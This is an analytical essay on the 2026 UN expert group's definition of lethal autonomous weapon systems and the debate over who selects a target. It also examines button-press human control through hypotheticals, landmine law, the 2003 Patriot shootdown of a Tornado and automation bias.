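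The exclusion partly supports the view that planning counts as human intervention, because it takes the planners' choice into account if they chose a specific target. Without it, a missile could have counted as autonomous even if planners had chosen its target a week earlier and the crew merely launched it, since the main clause mentions only the human "operating the system". A programmer's choices never count under the exclusion, because a programmer is not one of the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack. The United Arab Emirates stressed this distinction between designing a weapon and deciding on an attack.

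Several states wanted to change the sentence on parameters. China called it vague and proposed deleting it because it might cover missiles that involve human intervention. Deleting it would have made it possible to argue again that people "identify" targets by writing profiles. The chair warned that deleting parts of the text would tear it apart.

Israel made a more precise objection, that a person who determines "a set of potential targets" may have done what the exclusion describes. For example, a list of six known radar sites is a set of potential targets and also a group of specific ones, so the same list could place a weapon both inside and outside the category. Israel preferred an earlier version that referred to "a set of characteristics of potential targets". That wording would have removed most of the overlap, because the person would be listing characteristics rather than objects.

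The United States disliked the word "characteristics" for a different reason. In its view, the people who design a target set its characteristics, such as the length of a tank, while the people who program a weapon set the criteria for engaging a target, such as how close a match must be. The US delegation therefore wanted to drop "or characteristics thereof", or else to refer to people "setting criteria for the system to engage a target".

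The disagreement was mostly about drafting. Like the ICRC, the United States accepted that setting criteria alone does not take a weapon out of the category. Both would say that the munition in the valley selected the tank.

Distinguishing between setting criteria and determining a specific target can create problems for governments that want to protect existing defences. Czechia supported this distinction, but also asked the GGE not to include air and missile defences automatically in the category of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Under the distinction, a Phalanx in automatic mode belongs in that category, because it fires at incoming missiles that match its criteria without a sailor picking out any of them.

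### A specific group, or a group of specific targets

The June draft referred to "the specific target or group of targets", which left it unclear whether the group also had to be specific. On 11 August the chair suggested changing this to "specific target or specific group of targets". He regarded the change as stylistic, but it started the longest argument about who selects targets.

Pakistan explained that armed forces usually determine groups of targets by their characteristics, for example "all artillery north of the river". If such a group counts as specific, the exclusion applies whenever people set characteristics. This would contradict the sentence on parameters, which states that setting characteristics does not exclude a weapon, and the category would cover very little. Pakistan gave the example of a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time, which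 it called the standard case of what the GGE was supposed to address.

The ICRC had the same worry and proposed changing the word order to "group of specific targets". It argued that the law allows attacks only on specific military objectives, so each member of a group has to be specific even if the members are close together. It feared that states could otherwise read "group of targets" as a class, "such as tanks in general", and leave out a weapon that finds a tank within that class by itself.

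The two phrases mean different things. A person can pick out a specific group without knowing its members, for example by pointing to a convoy without counting the vehicles, but a group of specific targets requires someone to have picked out each vehicle. The chair said he had deliberately chosen the looser phrase. He argued that if people have to determine every member individually, the word "group" adds nothing and the text might as well read "specific target or targets".

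Russia also rejected the ICRC's word order. Its delegate said that this order might make a whole group the target, and that a system could then attack the group without anyone having to ensure that each member was acquired. The ICRC had a similar concern about the chair's wording, and later that morning Brazil listed Russia among the states that agreed with the ICRC. The transcript of the delegate's remarks relies on interpretation and speech recognition, so it is hard to be sure what Russia meant.

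More states sided with the ICRC. Switzerland worried that a specific group could be "all tanks in a populated area over an extended period of time". Bangladesh argued, according to the UN transcript of the afternoon session, that human control should not end with defining a category of targets. Mexico proposed deleting "group of", which would have restored the March wording. Austria and Switzerland were willing to accept this, and by the end of the day the chair regarded it as one of two remaining options.

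The other option was to keep his phrase and agree on what it meant. Norway moved in this direction overnight. According to the UN transcript for 1 September, it now understood the exclusion to apply only when the operator had determined one highly individual target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, or one highly individual group. Members of such a group share an identity because they are together in space and time, as in "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road".

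On Norway's reading, a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if an operator names three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield as its targets, but not if the operator names only one. The reason for this difference is unclear, since the operator chooses each of the three as carefully as the one. The more natural reading is that an operator who names three people has chosen three specific targets. But Norway's reading does prevent states from calling a scattered population a group.

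### How long a choice lasts

Brazil identified a problem that neither word order would solve. Some loitering munitions can be sent after a specific target and then search for hours or even days while the situation around it changes. A fire-and-forget missile arrives soon after its crew has assessed the target, but by the time a loitering munition strikes after a long search, its operator's assessment may be badly out of date. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland agreed that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels.

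That afternoon the chair added the words "and the moment of engagement". Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text, provided that both conditions had to be met. Türkiye opposed it for the same reason: weapons that choose when to strike a target designated by people would no longer be excluded from the category. It mentioned loitering munitions and fire-and-forget systems. Nigeria and Belgium feared that the addition would exclude more weapons. They seem to have been mistaken, since adding a condition to an exclusion can only narrow it.

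The practical objection was stronger. Singapore pointed out that nobody who launches a missile or torpedo at a moving target can know exactly when it will hit. The United Kingdom said the same of mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions. States then offered a series of replacements:

- The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil preferred to its own reference to time.
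- The United States proposed "the timing of the attack", because planners can consider timing without knowing the exact moment.
- Singapore replied that nobody can "determine" the weather or what an enemy will do, and proposed that personnel "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack".

India preferred to leave all of this to the later paragraphs on limiting an attack's duration and area. Israel argued that the essential question is who determines the target, and that a human has already made the critical judgement once the target has been determined.

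Israel is right that a long search does not mean the weapon selected the target. A weapon that spends three days looking for one particular lorry is still looking for the lorry that somebody chose. But Brazil was concerned that the person who chose it would know very little about the attack when it happened. A definition that excludes the weapon also exempts it from any special rules on duration.

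### What the chair put on record

On 4 September, before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record how he understood paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as "a particular formation" they have identified. He distinguished this from a "category or class of targets within which the system itself determines" what to identify, select and engage. Setting such a class does not stop a weapon from counting as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

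If the commander chose only "tanks in this valley", the munition selected the tank and counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. If she chose the four tanks that her staff had found by the bridge, people selected the target. The ICRC got nearly all of the meaning it wanted, though not its word order. So did Pakistan, which had asked for it to be put on record that characteristics alone do not make a group specific.

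The result also looks much like US policy. The US directive already treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, and a model of tank as a class of targets. The United States therefore had to concede little on this point, even though it is one of the states most reluctant to accept new rules.

The chair gave his explanation orally, and its legal weight is uncertain. He invited delegations to respond, and none disputed it. Türkiye spoke next, but said it would not discuss paragraph 25 and then said only that the paragraph was descriptive and open to later revision. If states eventually turn the text into a treaty, lawyers could consult the chair's statement as part of the drafting history where the wording is ambiguous. They would have less reason to do so if the treaty itself contained the example of the formation.

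In these remarks the chair described the exclusion in terms of the choice of target and did not mention time or circumstances. Under that description, Brazil's munition would fall outside the category even if it searched for the chosen target for days.

In the final week, states also argued about the paragraph's scope. Several, including the United States, Israel and India, wanted the main clause to refer to "lethal force". Panama asked what would then happen if a civilian lost a limb in an attack but survived. Sub-paragraph (b) addresses this by keeping a system in the category even when its use only injures people or damages objects. The chair asked states to read the sub-paragraph and the main clause as a package.

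States also argued about which components belong to one system. Russia wanted the text to cover weapons whose parts for finding, selecting and attacking targets are in separate units. Israel feared that the phrase "functionally integrated" would bring in outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. On 31 August the chair replaced it with "operate together", which most delegations could accept. If a headquarters computer that sends targets to a drone "operates together" with it, the two count as one system and no human selected the target. Australia understood the text to exclude decision-support systems that only supply information, but supplying information may be hard to distinguish from choosing a target when the computer sends it to the drone with no person in between.

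### A column of ten vehicles

The chair's example works well as long as the formation doesn't change. Suppose staff watch ten armoured vehicles driving north along a road, and a commander launches a loitering munition against that column. After a 40-minute flight, the munition hits one vehicle, which nobody picked individually.

Whether people chose that vehicle depends on what they chose as the target. It may have been the column as a formation, which can stay the same column while vehicles come and go, or the ten vehicles they saw. The table compares the two.

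| What happens before the strike | People chose the column | People chose the ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Chosen by people | Chosen by people |
| Three vehicles leave, and the munition hits one that stayed | Chosen by people | Chosen by people |
| Two vehicles join, and the munition hits one of them | Probably chosen by people | Not chosen by people |
| The column splits up, and the munition hits one of the original ten | Doubtful | Chosen by people |
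| The column leaves, and the munition hits another that has taken its place | Not chosen by people | Not chosen by people |

Norway's convoy, whose members share an identity because they are together in space and time, fits the reading that the target is the column as a whole. The ICRC's word order fits the reading that the target is a list of particular vehicles. The chair's phrase, a grouping that people "have themselves determined", fits both, so he did not settle whether vehicles that join the convoy are part of the target. The difference is serious if one of those vehicles is an ambulance or a lorry full of refugees. The duty to verify targets would still apply, but under the column reading the definition would treat a strike on that vehicle as one whose target people had chosen.

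The case of the second column is more troubling, because the munition may be unable to detect the change. If its instructions are to attack "armoured vehicles on this stretch of road", it will attack either column in the same way. The commander had a particular formation in mind but specified only a class of target, so the step that Sari calls individuation is missing.

It would therefore be better for the exclusion to depend on what ties the weapon to the group. The munition could follow the column continuously from launch and break off if it loses track, or it could be launched from so close that no other column could arrive in time. If neither is true, the munition is searching for a kind of target, even if somebody once saw a suitable example.

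On this approach, the time that passes affects whether the exclusion applies, even without Brazil's amendment. After two minutes, "armoured vehicles on this road" almost certainly still refers to the ten that the staff saw, but after six hours it could refer to any vehicles of that kind. Israel was right to ask who determined the target, but the answer can change while the weapon is in the air.

A difficulty remains because paragraph 25 characterizes systems rather than individual launches. In the morning, a munition could attack a column it has tracked since launch, and in the afternoon the same munition could search the valley for tanks. Because the chair stated that the words "is capable of" govern the paragraph, such a munition may belong to the category in both uses.

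### The Review Conference and the next two years

The Dutch foreign minister announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report recommended that the treaty's review conference in November endorse the agreed elements of an instrument, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue.

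The second recommendation was harder. On the first morning of the group's final session, Brazil spoke for 39 parties to the treaty, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that considered the June draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, 66 of them parties. Those 66 are just over half of the treaty's 128 parties, but any one party can block a consensus.

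The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory committee, records their positions after the report's adoption. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of deliberation would resolve nothing. It was also disappointed with the report, from which the group had deleted important paragraphs after a few delegations demanded last-minute changes. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. The United Kingdom hoped for a mandate that built on the report and could command broad support, while China asked for one acceptable to everyone. Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

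The conference's two-year extension left the instrument's legal status open, a compromise that gave neither Austria nor Russia what it had asked for. Austria can point out that the work is still directed at an instrument, and Russia can point out that nobody has committed to new law.

States will probably dispute paragraph 25 again during those two years. Under sub-paragraph (c), they may still modify the characterization and include or exclude particular types of system. Pakistan and Switzerland had stressed that it was only a working text, which is partly why they could accept its ambiguities.

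A broad reading suits governments and organisations that want strict rules to cover as many weapons as possible. The ICRC (2026) called the paragraph the foundation for all the later provisions, including the prohibitions, and insisted before the final session that states must not weaken or narrow it. A narrow reading suits states that make or use loitering munitions and do not want special rules for them. If "specific group" can mean all the air defence radars in a province, the Harpy may fall outside the category. Israel, which makes the Harpy, did not argue for this reading. It said that the text should cover weapons when people choose only the characteristics of their targets.

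The United States uses a broad definition even though it opposes a ban. Norway wanted a broad category partly because the paragraph creates no obligations of its own, so states could include a weapon now and later decide that it needs no special rules. Norway expected that adding a weapon after it had been left out would be much harder, because the governments that had got it excluded would have little reason to let it back in.

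## When a person presses a button because a signal tells them to

Whether the UN text covers a weapon depends on whether a human intervenes, but the drafts never defined an intervention. A government could therefore argue that a weapon isn't covered because a soldier presses a button before each shot. A useful first test of that argument is a case in which pressing the button contributes almost nothing.

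Suppose an army places a gun beside a road. A sensor compares passing vehicles with a stored profile of an enemy troop carrier. When it finds a match, the gun aims itself and a lamp lights in a room several kilometres away. The soldier in the room has orders to press "fire" whenever the lamp lights. He can't see the road, and nobody has told him what triggers the lamp. He is attentive and obedient, so he presses every time.

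If an engineer replaces the soldier with a wire from the lamp to the firing circuit, the gun will fire at the same vehicles, perhaps a second sooner. It will now be an autonomous weapon under the US definition and most others that cover existing weapons. If the soldier's press was a human intervention, the wire has made the gun autonomous without changing which vehicles it destroys.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb goes on. It concludes that a human has fired the weapon but that human control over it is "far from meaningful". Its example at the other extreme is someone who kills an enemy with a sword. The paper cites the philosopher Peter Asaro for the light bulb example and notes that the organization Article 36 used a similar one.

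Most modern attacks fall in between. Like the soldier with the lamp, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on machines, in this case sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still regard the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge about the weapon, the potential targets and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. The soldier gets hardly any information from the lamp on which to base such a judgment.

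### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the army gives the soldier a camera but doesn't change his orders. If the sensor mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, he can now see the passengers. If he presses the button anyway, the gun fires as it would have with the wire, so the camera doesn't help the people on the bus. But it greatly affects the soldier's guilt, because he has knowingly fired on civilians and probably couldn't excuse himself by pointing to his orders. Without the camera, a court might have found that nobody knew enough to be guilty.

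Suppose the army takes the camera away but lets him refuse. He still knows nothing about any particular vehicle, so he has no reason to refuse the sixteenth alert rather than the seventeenth. But if the lamp usually lights twice a day and one morning lights 40 times in a minute, he can guess that the sensor has failed and stop pressing, whereas the wire would have fired 40 times. This is a modest safeguard against the runaway failures that McFarland worried about.

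Permission to refuse may matter even when the sensor is right. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, make a case against autonomous weapons that would hold even if the weapons followed the rules of combat better than people do. A soldier with a camera and some discretion might spare a truck full of retreating conscripts, although the law would let him fire. His commanders might not welcome this, and a soldier ordered to press the button at every signal could spare the conscripts only by disobeying. Requiring a person to press the button therefore does not create a chance of mercy unless that person has discretion.

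Even a soldier with a camera and full discretion needs time. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose demand for full awareness Cook criticised, calls for "active cognitive participation" and enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what accidental harm might follow. If the gun has to fire within half a second, the soldier can't do any of this. More time helps only if he can use it. An hour in the windowless room is nearly useless unless he can, for example, telephone an observer near the road.

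Technology could shorten the time further. In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) considers soldiers who might one day fire weapons through brain implants. In the active mode, a soldier fires by imagining pushing a button. In the reactive mode, the implant captures a neural signal evoked by a stimulus, and the system translates it into a command to fire if the soldier deems the target lawful. Koecke argues that such a soldier becomes a means of warfare himself, and questions how much control he keeps over the targeting decision in the reactive mode. The soldier with the lamp may be in a similar position, because after several hundred alerts he might press the button before thinking.

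Suppose instead that the soldier wrote the sensor's profile and chose the road and the hours of operation. He knows what the lamp means, and he applies his own rule when he presses the button. But he made his contribution before the lamp lit. If the engineer installed the wire the next day, the soldier would be in the same position as someone who programs and launches a Harpy.

This variant also shows what the original arrangement lacked. Article 36 accepts that information about the aim of an attack, the technology and the surroundings may come from many people and machines, but argues that it has to come together at some point so that somebody can make an informed judgement. In the original case, an engineer understands the sensor, an officer knows the aim and a scout may know the road, but the person who fires knows none of these things.

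Finally, suppose the gun fires three seconds after the lamp lights unless the soldier presses "stop". As long as he pays attention and has a camera, he can prevent the same attacks as before. But if he does nothing, the gun now fires. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) contrasts the Patriot air defence system, which it says needs someone to press "Confirm", with the Phalanx, whose crew can press "Abort". If a Phalanx crew were distracted, overloaded with data or dead at their posts, the article notes, the gun would continue to fire.

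If the soldier sleeps through 100 alerts, 10 of them false, a weapon that attacks only when the soldier presses "fire" will launch no attacks, which prevents 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. A weapon that attacks unless the soldier presses "stop" will launch all 100. Someone who cares most about preventing wrongful attacks will therefore prefer to require approval, but a ship's captain under missile attack may well prefer a veto.

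### Four tests of intervention

Whether the soldier intervened depends on which test we apply. Four seem plausible:

- **Necessity:** the shot would not have happened without the press.
- **Alternatives:** the soldier could have done otherwise.
- **Knowledge:** he knew enough to judge the attack.
- **Dependence:** whether he pressed depended on whether the target was lawful.

The table applies them to the gun by the road.

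| Arrangement | Necessity | Alternatives | Knowledge | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only, must press | Yes | Only by disobeying | No | No |
| Camera, must press and always obeys | Yes | Only by disobeying | Yes | No |
| Lamp only, may refuse | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Lamp only, must press, wrote the profile | Yes | Only by disobeying | In part | Not at the time of the press |
| Camera and discretion, half a second | Yes | Barely | No | Hardly |
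| Camera, discretion and time | Yes | Yes | Yes | If he uses them |
| Camera and time, "stop" button | No press needed | Yes | Yes | If he uses them |
| Wire | No press | No one to ask about | No one to ask about | No one to ask about |

The easiest test to apply is whether the soldier's press was necessary for the shot, but passing it shows very little, because the bulb in the signal lamp was necessary too. The test can also be too strict. If two soldiers have the same orders and either button fires the gun, neither press is necessary when both soldiers press, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody fired.

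The test of alternatives excludes a soldier whose hand someone else forces onto the button. It is less helpful when he can physically refuse but would face a court martial for doing so. A soldier who tosses a coin to decide whether to fire also passes the test, because he could have done otherwise, even though his decision has nothing to do with the target.

Horowitz and Scharre base meaningful human control mainly on knowledge. They require informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. The soldier with a camera who presses the button no matter what he sees is a problem for this account, because he has all the information he needs and doesn't use it. They could reply that he isn't really making decisions. That seems right, but then a decision requires more than information and awareness. What he sees must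 also be able to change what he does.

The test of dependence makes this requirement explicit, but it should cover only cases where the lamp is lit. Even in the original case, the soldier presses more often for troop carriers than for buses, because the sensor lights the lamp more often for troop carriers. The test should therefore compare how often he presses when the alert is right with how often he presses when it is wrong.

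The dependence test measures only what the person adds, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition applies to the whole system of people and equipment. A gun with an excellent sensor might satisfy much of the tracking condition even with the wire installed. The dependence test is therefore better suited to finding out whether the person intervened than whether the attack was under control.

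### The last test in numbers

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the lamp lights 1,000 times. In 900 cases the vehicle is a lawful target, and in the other 100 it isn't, so the alert is false. The table compares the average results for each of four soldiers.

| How the soldier responds | Wrong attacks stopped | Right attacks lost | Attacks that go ahead | Share of those that are wrong |
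|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejects 30% of false alerts and 5% of true ones | 30 | 45 | 925 | 7.6% |
| Rejects 7.5% of all alerts at random | 7.5 | 67.5 | 925 | 10% |
| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10% |

The second and third soldiers reject the same number of alerts, but the second stops four times as many wrong attacks. The fourth stops the most wrong attacks, but only because he stops half of all attacks. A switch on the wire that failed half the time would achieve the same result.

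The general rule is simple. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are false, *a* the probability that the soldier presses when an alert is true, and *b* the probability that he presses when it is false. The share of attacks that are wrong is then

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

For the second soldier, *p* is 0.1, *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.7, which gives 0.07 / 0.925, or about 7.6%. If *a* and *b* are equal and above zero, they cancel out and the result is *p*, the same share as with the wire. The press may then reduce the number of attacks, but it doesn't improve on the sensor's ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. It does that only if *b* is smaller than *a*. If *b* is larger, the soldier makes the attacks less accurate.

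A soldier can pass this test and still not be worth having. The second soldier prevents 30 wrong attacks but also prevents 45 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed right one. Most people would accept that for a gun beside a road used by buses, but they might not for a ship's last defence, where one missed missile could kill the crew.

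The trade-off also gets worse as the sensor improves. Suppose a better sensor produces only 10 false alerts in 1,000, and the same soldier rejects the same proportions as before. He now stops 3 wrong attacks and loses about 50 right ones, so keeping him is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is more than 16 times as bad as losing a right one. An army that only counts right and wrong attacks will be increasingly tempted to install the wire, even though the soldier is as good as ever at telling true alerts from false ones.

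It can also be hard to tell which kind of soldier someone is. The second soldier approves 92.5% of alerts, so he would approve 20 in a row about one time in five. A short record without any refusals therefore doesn't prove that a soldier approves alerts without judging them. The army could learn more by including known false alerts in exercises, though soldiers may behave differently in combat.

The test has no natural threshold either. A soldier who rejects 6% of false alerts and 5% of true ones makes a difference, but a very small one. A treaty that used this test would have to specify how large the difference must be, and states would find that at least as hard to agree on as the word "meaningful".

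### How the three views classify the gun

The soldier's press matters a great deal if autonomy depends on what the machine does after activation. The gun with the lamp cannot engage anything until someone presses the button, so it isn't autonomous under the US directive, whereas the gun with the wire is.

The gun with the lamp doesn't seem to be semi-autonomous under the directive either, because the soldier doesn't know what is on the road and so hasn't selected any targets in the ordinary sense. The gun might then belong to neither category. A lenient lawyer could argue that the soldier selects each vehicle by pressing the button. That would make the gun semi-autonomous and exempt it from the senior review that the wired version would need.

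The UN drafts lead to a similar result. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention "in the execution of these tasks". The sensor identifies and selects the vehicle, but the soldier takes part in engaging it, so on a literal reading the gun is excluded. The earlier choice between "and" and "and/or" makes no difference, because every draft required the weapon to engage the target by itself. Chile's delegate seemed to read the text this way on 31 August 2026, when, according to the UN transcript, Chile distinguished lethal autonomous weapon systems from systems in which identifying or engaging the target "remains in human hands".

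A broader reading is possible, because to intervene normally means to step into a process and affect its outcome, and this soldier steps in without affecting anything. India's delegate came close to this idea in the same session by distinguishing "nominal input" from input that would "effectively remove autonomy". But India was discussing the difference between identifying potential targets and determining specific ones, not pressing a button on cue. The June 2026 draft lists human acts that do not take a weapon out of the category, such as designing or programming it, but the list does not include pressing a button on cue.

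States that want the characterization to cover the gun could add, for example, that a person's approval does not exclude a system if that person lacks the information, time or authority to refuse. The characterization would then depend partly on the quality of the human role, which several governments have tried to avoid.

The distinction between weapons and decision-support systems raises the same difficulty. A human decision is supposed to come between a decision-support system and an attack, but Sari notes that automation may reduce that decision to confirmation. The sensor and lamp are a crude decision-support system attached to an ordinary gun if the soldier's press counts as a decision, and part of an autonomous weapon if it doesn't.

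If the quality of the human role matters most, the wire changes almost nothing. Under Article 36's second premise, this kind of press is not real control, and under its 2016 definition, the gun is a lethal autonomous weapon system with or without the soldier. The arrangement looks like L3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, which requires a person's approval. But they distinguish meaningful control from "perfunctory" control, and this approval is almost entirely perfunctory.

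People who count earlier decisions would also treat the two guns alike, but might find both acceptable. In McFarland's terms, the soldier and the wire each carry out a decision process that other people defined. If those people closed the road to civilians and tested the sensor thoroughly, they may have controlled the attack well enough without the soldier. McFarland reserves "human intervention" for direct acts, so he would probably say that the gun with the lamp involves more intervention than the gun with the wire, but hardly any more control.

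The difference between the soldier and the wire is therefore important only under the functional view. This is awkward because the view's main attraction was that it judged weapons by what they do, and the two guns do the same thing to the same vehicles.

### The case for a clear line

A defender of the functional view can reply that rules have to be enforceable. An inspector can trace a circuit to find out whether the gun fires without a press, and investigators can check a log to see whether somebody pressed, but nobody can inspect what a soldier was thinking. On this argument, a rule that misjudges a few odd cases is better than one that no one can apply.

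The Strategist agrees that requiring a human in the loop gives a very clear line for drafting a ban. It divides lethal targeting into three functions: defining a class of targets, selecting a target and engaging it. It calls the Patriot one-third autonomous because people write its targeting criteria and must confirm each engagement. The Phalanx and naval mines are two-thirds autonomous because people only define the targets. This score is easy to calculate but doesn't account for what the person knows, so the gun with the lamp would score one-third, the same as a Patriot with an expert crew.

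The line would also ban weapons in use for decades, including the Phalanx and anti-tank mines. The article suggests that states could either withdraw these weapons or exempt defensive systems. Neither choice would affect the gun with the lamp. A strict rule about the final act would therefore allow that gun, even though its operator knows nothing, while prohibiting a gun whose trained crew is watching the sky.

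An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, argues that the demand for a button is a misunderstanding, because meaningful human control was always about processes and rules that humans create and govern, never about direct physical control of a weapon. This is a fair reading of Article 36, which has never required a person to press a button for every shot. But Article 36 does want a person to start each attack with a positive action, so the physical act also matters to it.

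The line between a person who presses a button when signaled and a wire that carries the signal straight to the weapon may also be less clear than it looks. An engineer can install the wire in an afternoon, or make the same change in software and leave nothing for an inspector to see. One press might release a single shell or a thousand drones. A log can show that somebody pressed the button, but an army could satisfy a rule requiring a press by hiring people to press whenever a lamp lights.

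A compulsory press has some value even when the person knows very little. It limits the rate of fire, since a soldier who needs two seconds for each press can release at most 1,800 shots an hour. It gives the army someone who might notice an unusual burst of alerts, such as 40 in a minute. It also makes it easier to add a camera and the right to refuse later, because a person is already at the button.

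These benefits justify requiring a button press for some weapons, but not exempting every weapon that requires one from all other rules. A clear rule about the final act seems to work better as a minimum standard than as a way to exclude weapons from the category of autonomous weapons.

### Command-fired and victim-activated mines

The law on landmines already distinguishes between mines set off by a soldier and mines set off by the victim. The Claymore, an American mine that stands above the ground and fires steel balls in an arc of about 60 degrees, can work either way. A soldier can set it off with a hand-held device at the end of a cable, or rig it with a tripwire so that the victim sets it off.

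The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines for its member states, defining them as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A Claymore mine with a tripwire meets this definition, but the same mine set up for a soldier to fire on command does not, because the victim's presence doesn't make it explode.

The definition does not require the soldier who fires the mine to see or know anything. If soldiers connected the tripwire to a lamp and ordered someone to fire the Claymore whenever the lamp lit, the ban would not apply on a literal reading, because a soldier would fire each mine. One could argue that the victim's contact still causes the explosion and the soldier only relays the signal, but the text gives little guidance on this.

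The US Army's Spider system comes close to having a person fire because a signal tells them to. Soldiers place small grenade launchers on the ground with tripwires attached. When someone disturbs a tripwire, a signal goes to a soldier at a control station, who decides whether to fire. The Army calls this "man-in-the-loop" control. The original design included a "battlefield override", which would have let the tripwire fire the grenades directly, but the Army reportedly dropped it.

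The override served the same purpose as the engineer's wire. Without the override, Spider complies with the Ottawa Convention, which the United States never joined. This suggests that a clear rule can influence weapon design even in states it doesn't bind, although the United States also had its own reasons for moving away from long-lasting mines.

Spider's operator can't tell from a tripwire signal alone whether a soldier, a farmer or an animal touched the wire. He can make an informed decision if someone is watching the ground. Otherwise, he is in much the same position as the soldier in the windowless room, except that he may refuse.

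This difference probably matters little for the Claymore under the Ottawa Convention because the mine's firing cable is usually about 30 metres long. A soldier that close can often see who is in front of the mine, so whoever fires it by command normally knows who the target is. Someone firing by radio may be kilometres away and have only a signal to go on. The precedent therefore supports judging human intervention by the final act mainly for weapons whose operators have to be nearby.

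Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which also regulates mines, offers a more useful model. Its definition of a mine, which Sari quotes, likewise covers munitions exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. But the protocol separately covers "other devices", including hand-placed munitions that people set off manually or by remote control. Its general rules against attacking civilians and against indiscriminate use apply to both categories. Firing a Claymore by command therefore changes which of the protocol's rules apply, but the soldier must still follow these general ones.

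The protocol also takes account of human supervision when the victim, not a soldier, sets off the mine. It normally requires soldiers to mark, fence and monitor the area around anti-personnel mines that do not destroy themselves. For directional mines such as a Claymore with a tripwire, it lifts that requirement for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them is close by and monitors the area to keep civilians out.

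States could treat autonomous weapons similarly. They could put weapons that need a button press for each attack in a separate category, and require that the person pressing the button has a view of the target, time to check it and permission to refuse. The gun by the road would fail all three requirements, and states would not first have to decide whether it is autonomous.

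## Approving and stopping attacks in practice

Unlike the soldier with the lamp, most operators can refuse to fire, and some can stop an attack that a weapon has already begun. Whether these powers protect anyone depends on how often operators use them and whether they block the right attacks.

### The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which American investigators assisted.

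The summary describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters except for a radio relay with another battery. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and launched the missiles themselves.

The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Patriot system began to track the Tornado. Its computer recognised hostile missiles partly by how they flew. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, were very broad because they had to fit the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, so the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.

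They then sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's answering equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, so it could try only the encrypted one.

Unlike the soldier with the lamp, this crew could refuse, and they had a minute to do so, which is a long time in air defence. The board considered the American crew fully trained, although The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as "inexperienced". The problem was their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had prepared them for generic threats but not for recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

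The crew had good reasons to fire, so their approval was not simply a rubber stamp. If the symbol was right, waiting might have killed them. They also had no information that contradicted it, because they could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft that a headquarters would have had. Of the four tests in the previous section, the launch passes necessity and alternatives. It does poorly on knowledge, and therefore on dependence, since the crew's decision rested almost entirely on the computer's classification. Another minute would have helped mainly because the aircraft would have turned.

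The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the Tornado. The board found that contributory factors included those rules, the broad criteria, training, the missing code, faulty equipment and the planning of air routes. The recommendations in the published summary concern identification equipment, airspace planning and liaison. None would directly change how a Patriot crew decides whether to fire, and any such change was up to the US Army.

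Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that Patriots also nearly shot down another F-18. The causes may have differed, but a second fatal mistake so soon makes it harder to blame the first on one aircraft's faulty equipment.

### Automation bias in experiments

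Experiments can measure how often operators accept bad advice because the researchers know the right answer. Accident inquiries can't establish this rate, since they start from cases that went wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Psychologists have also documented the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

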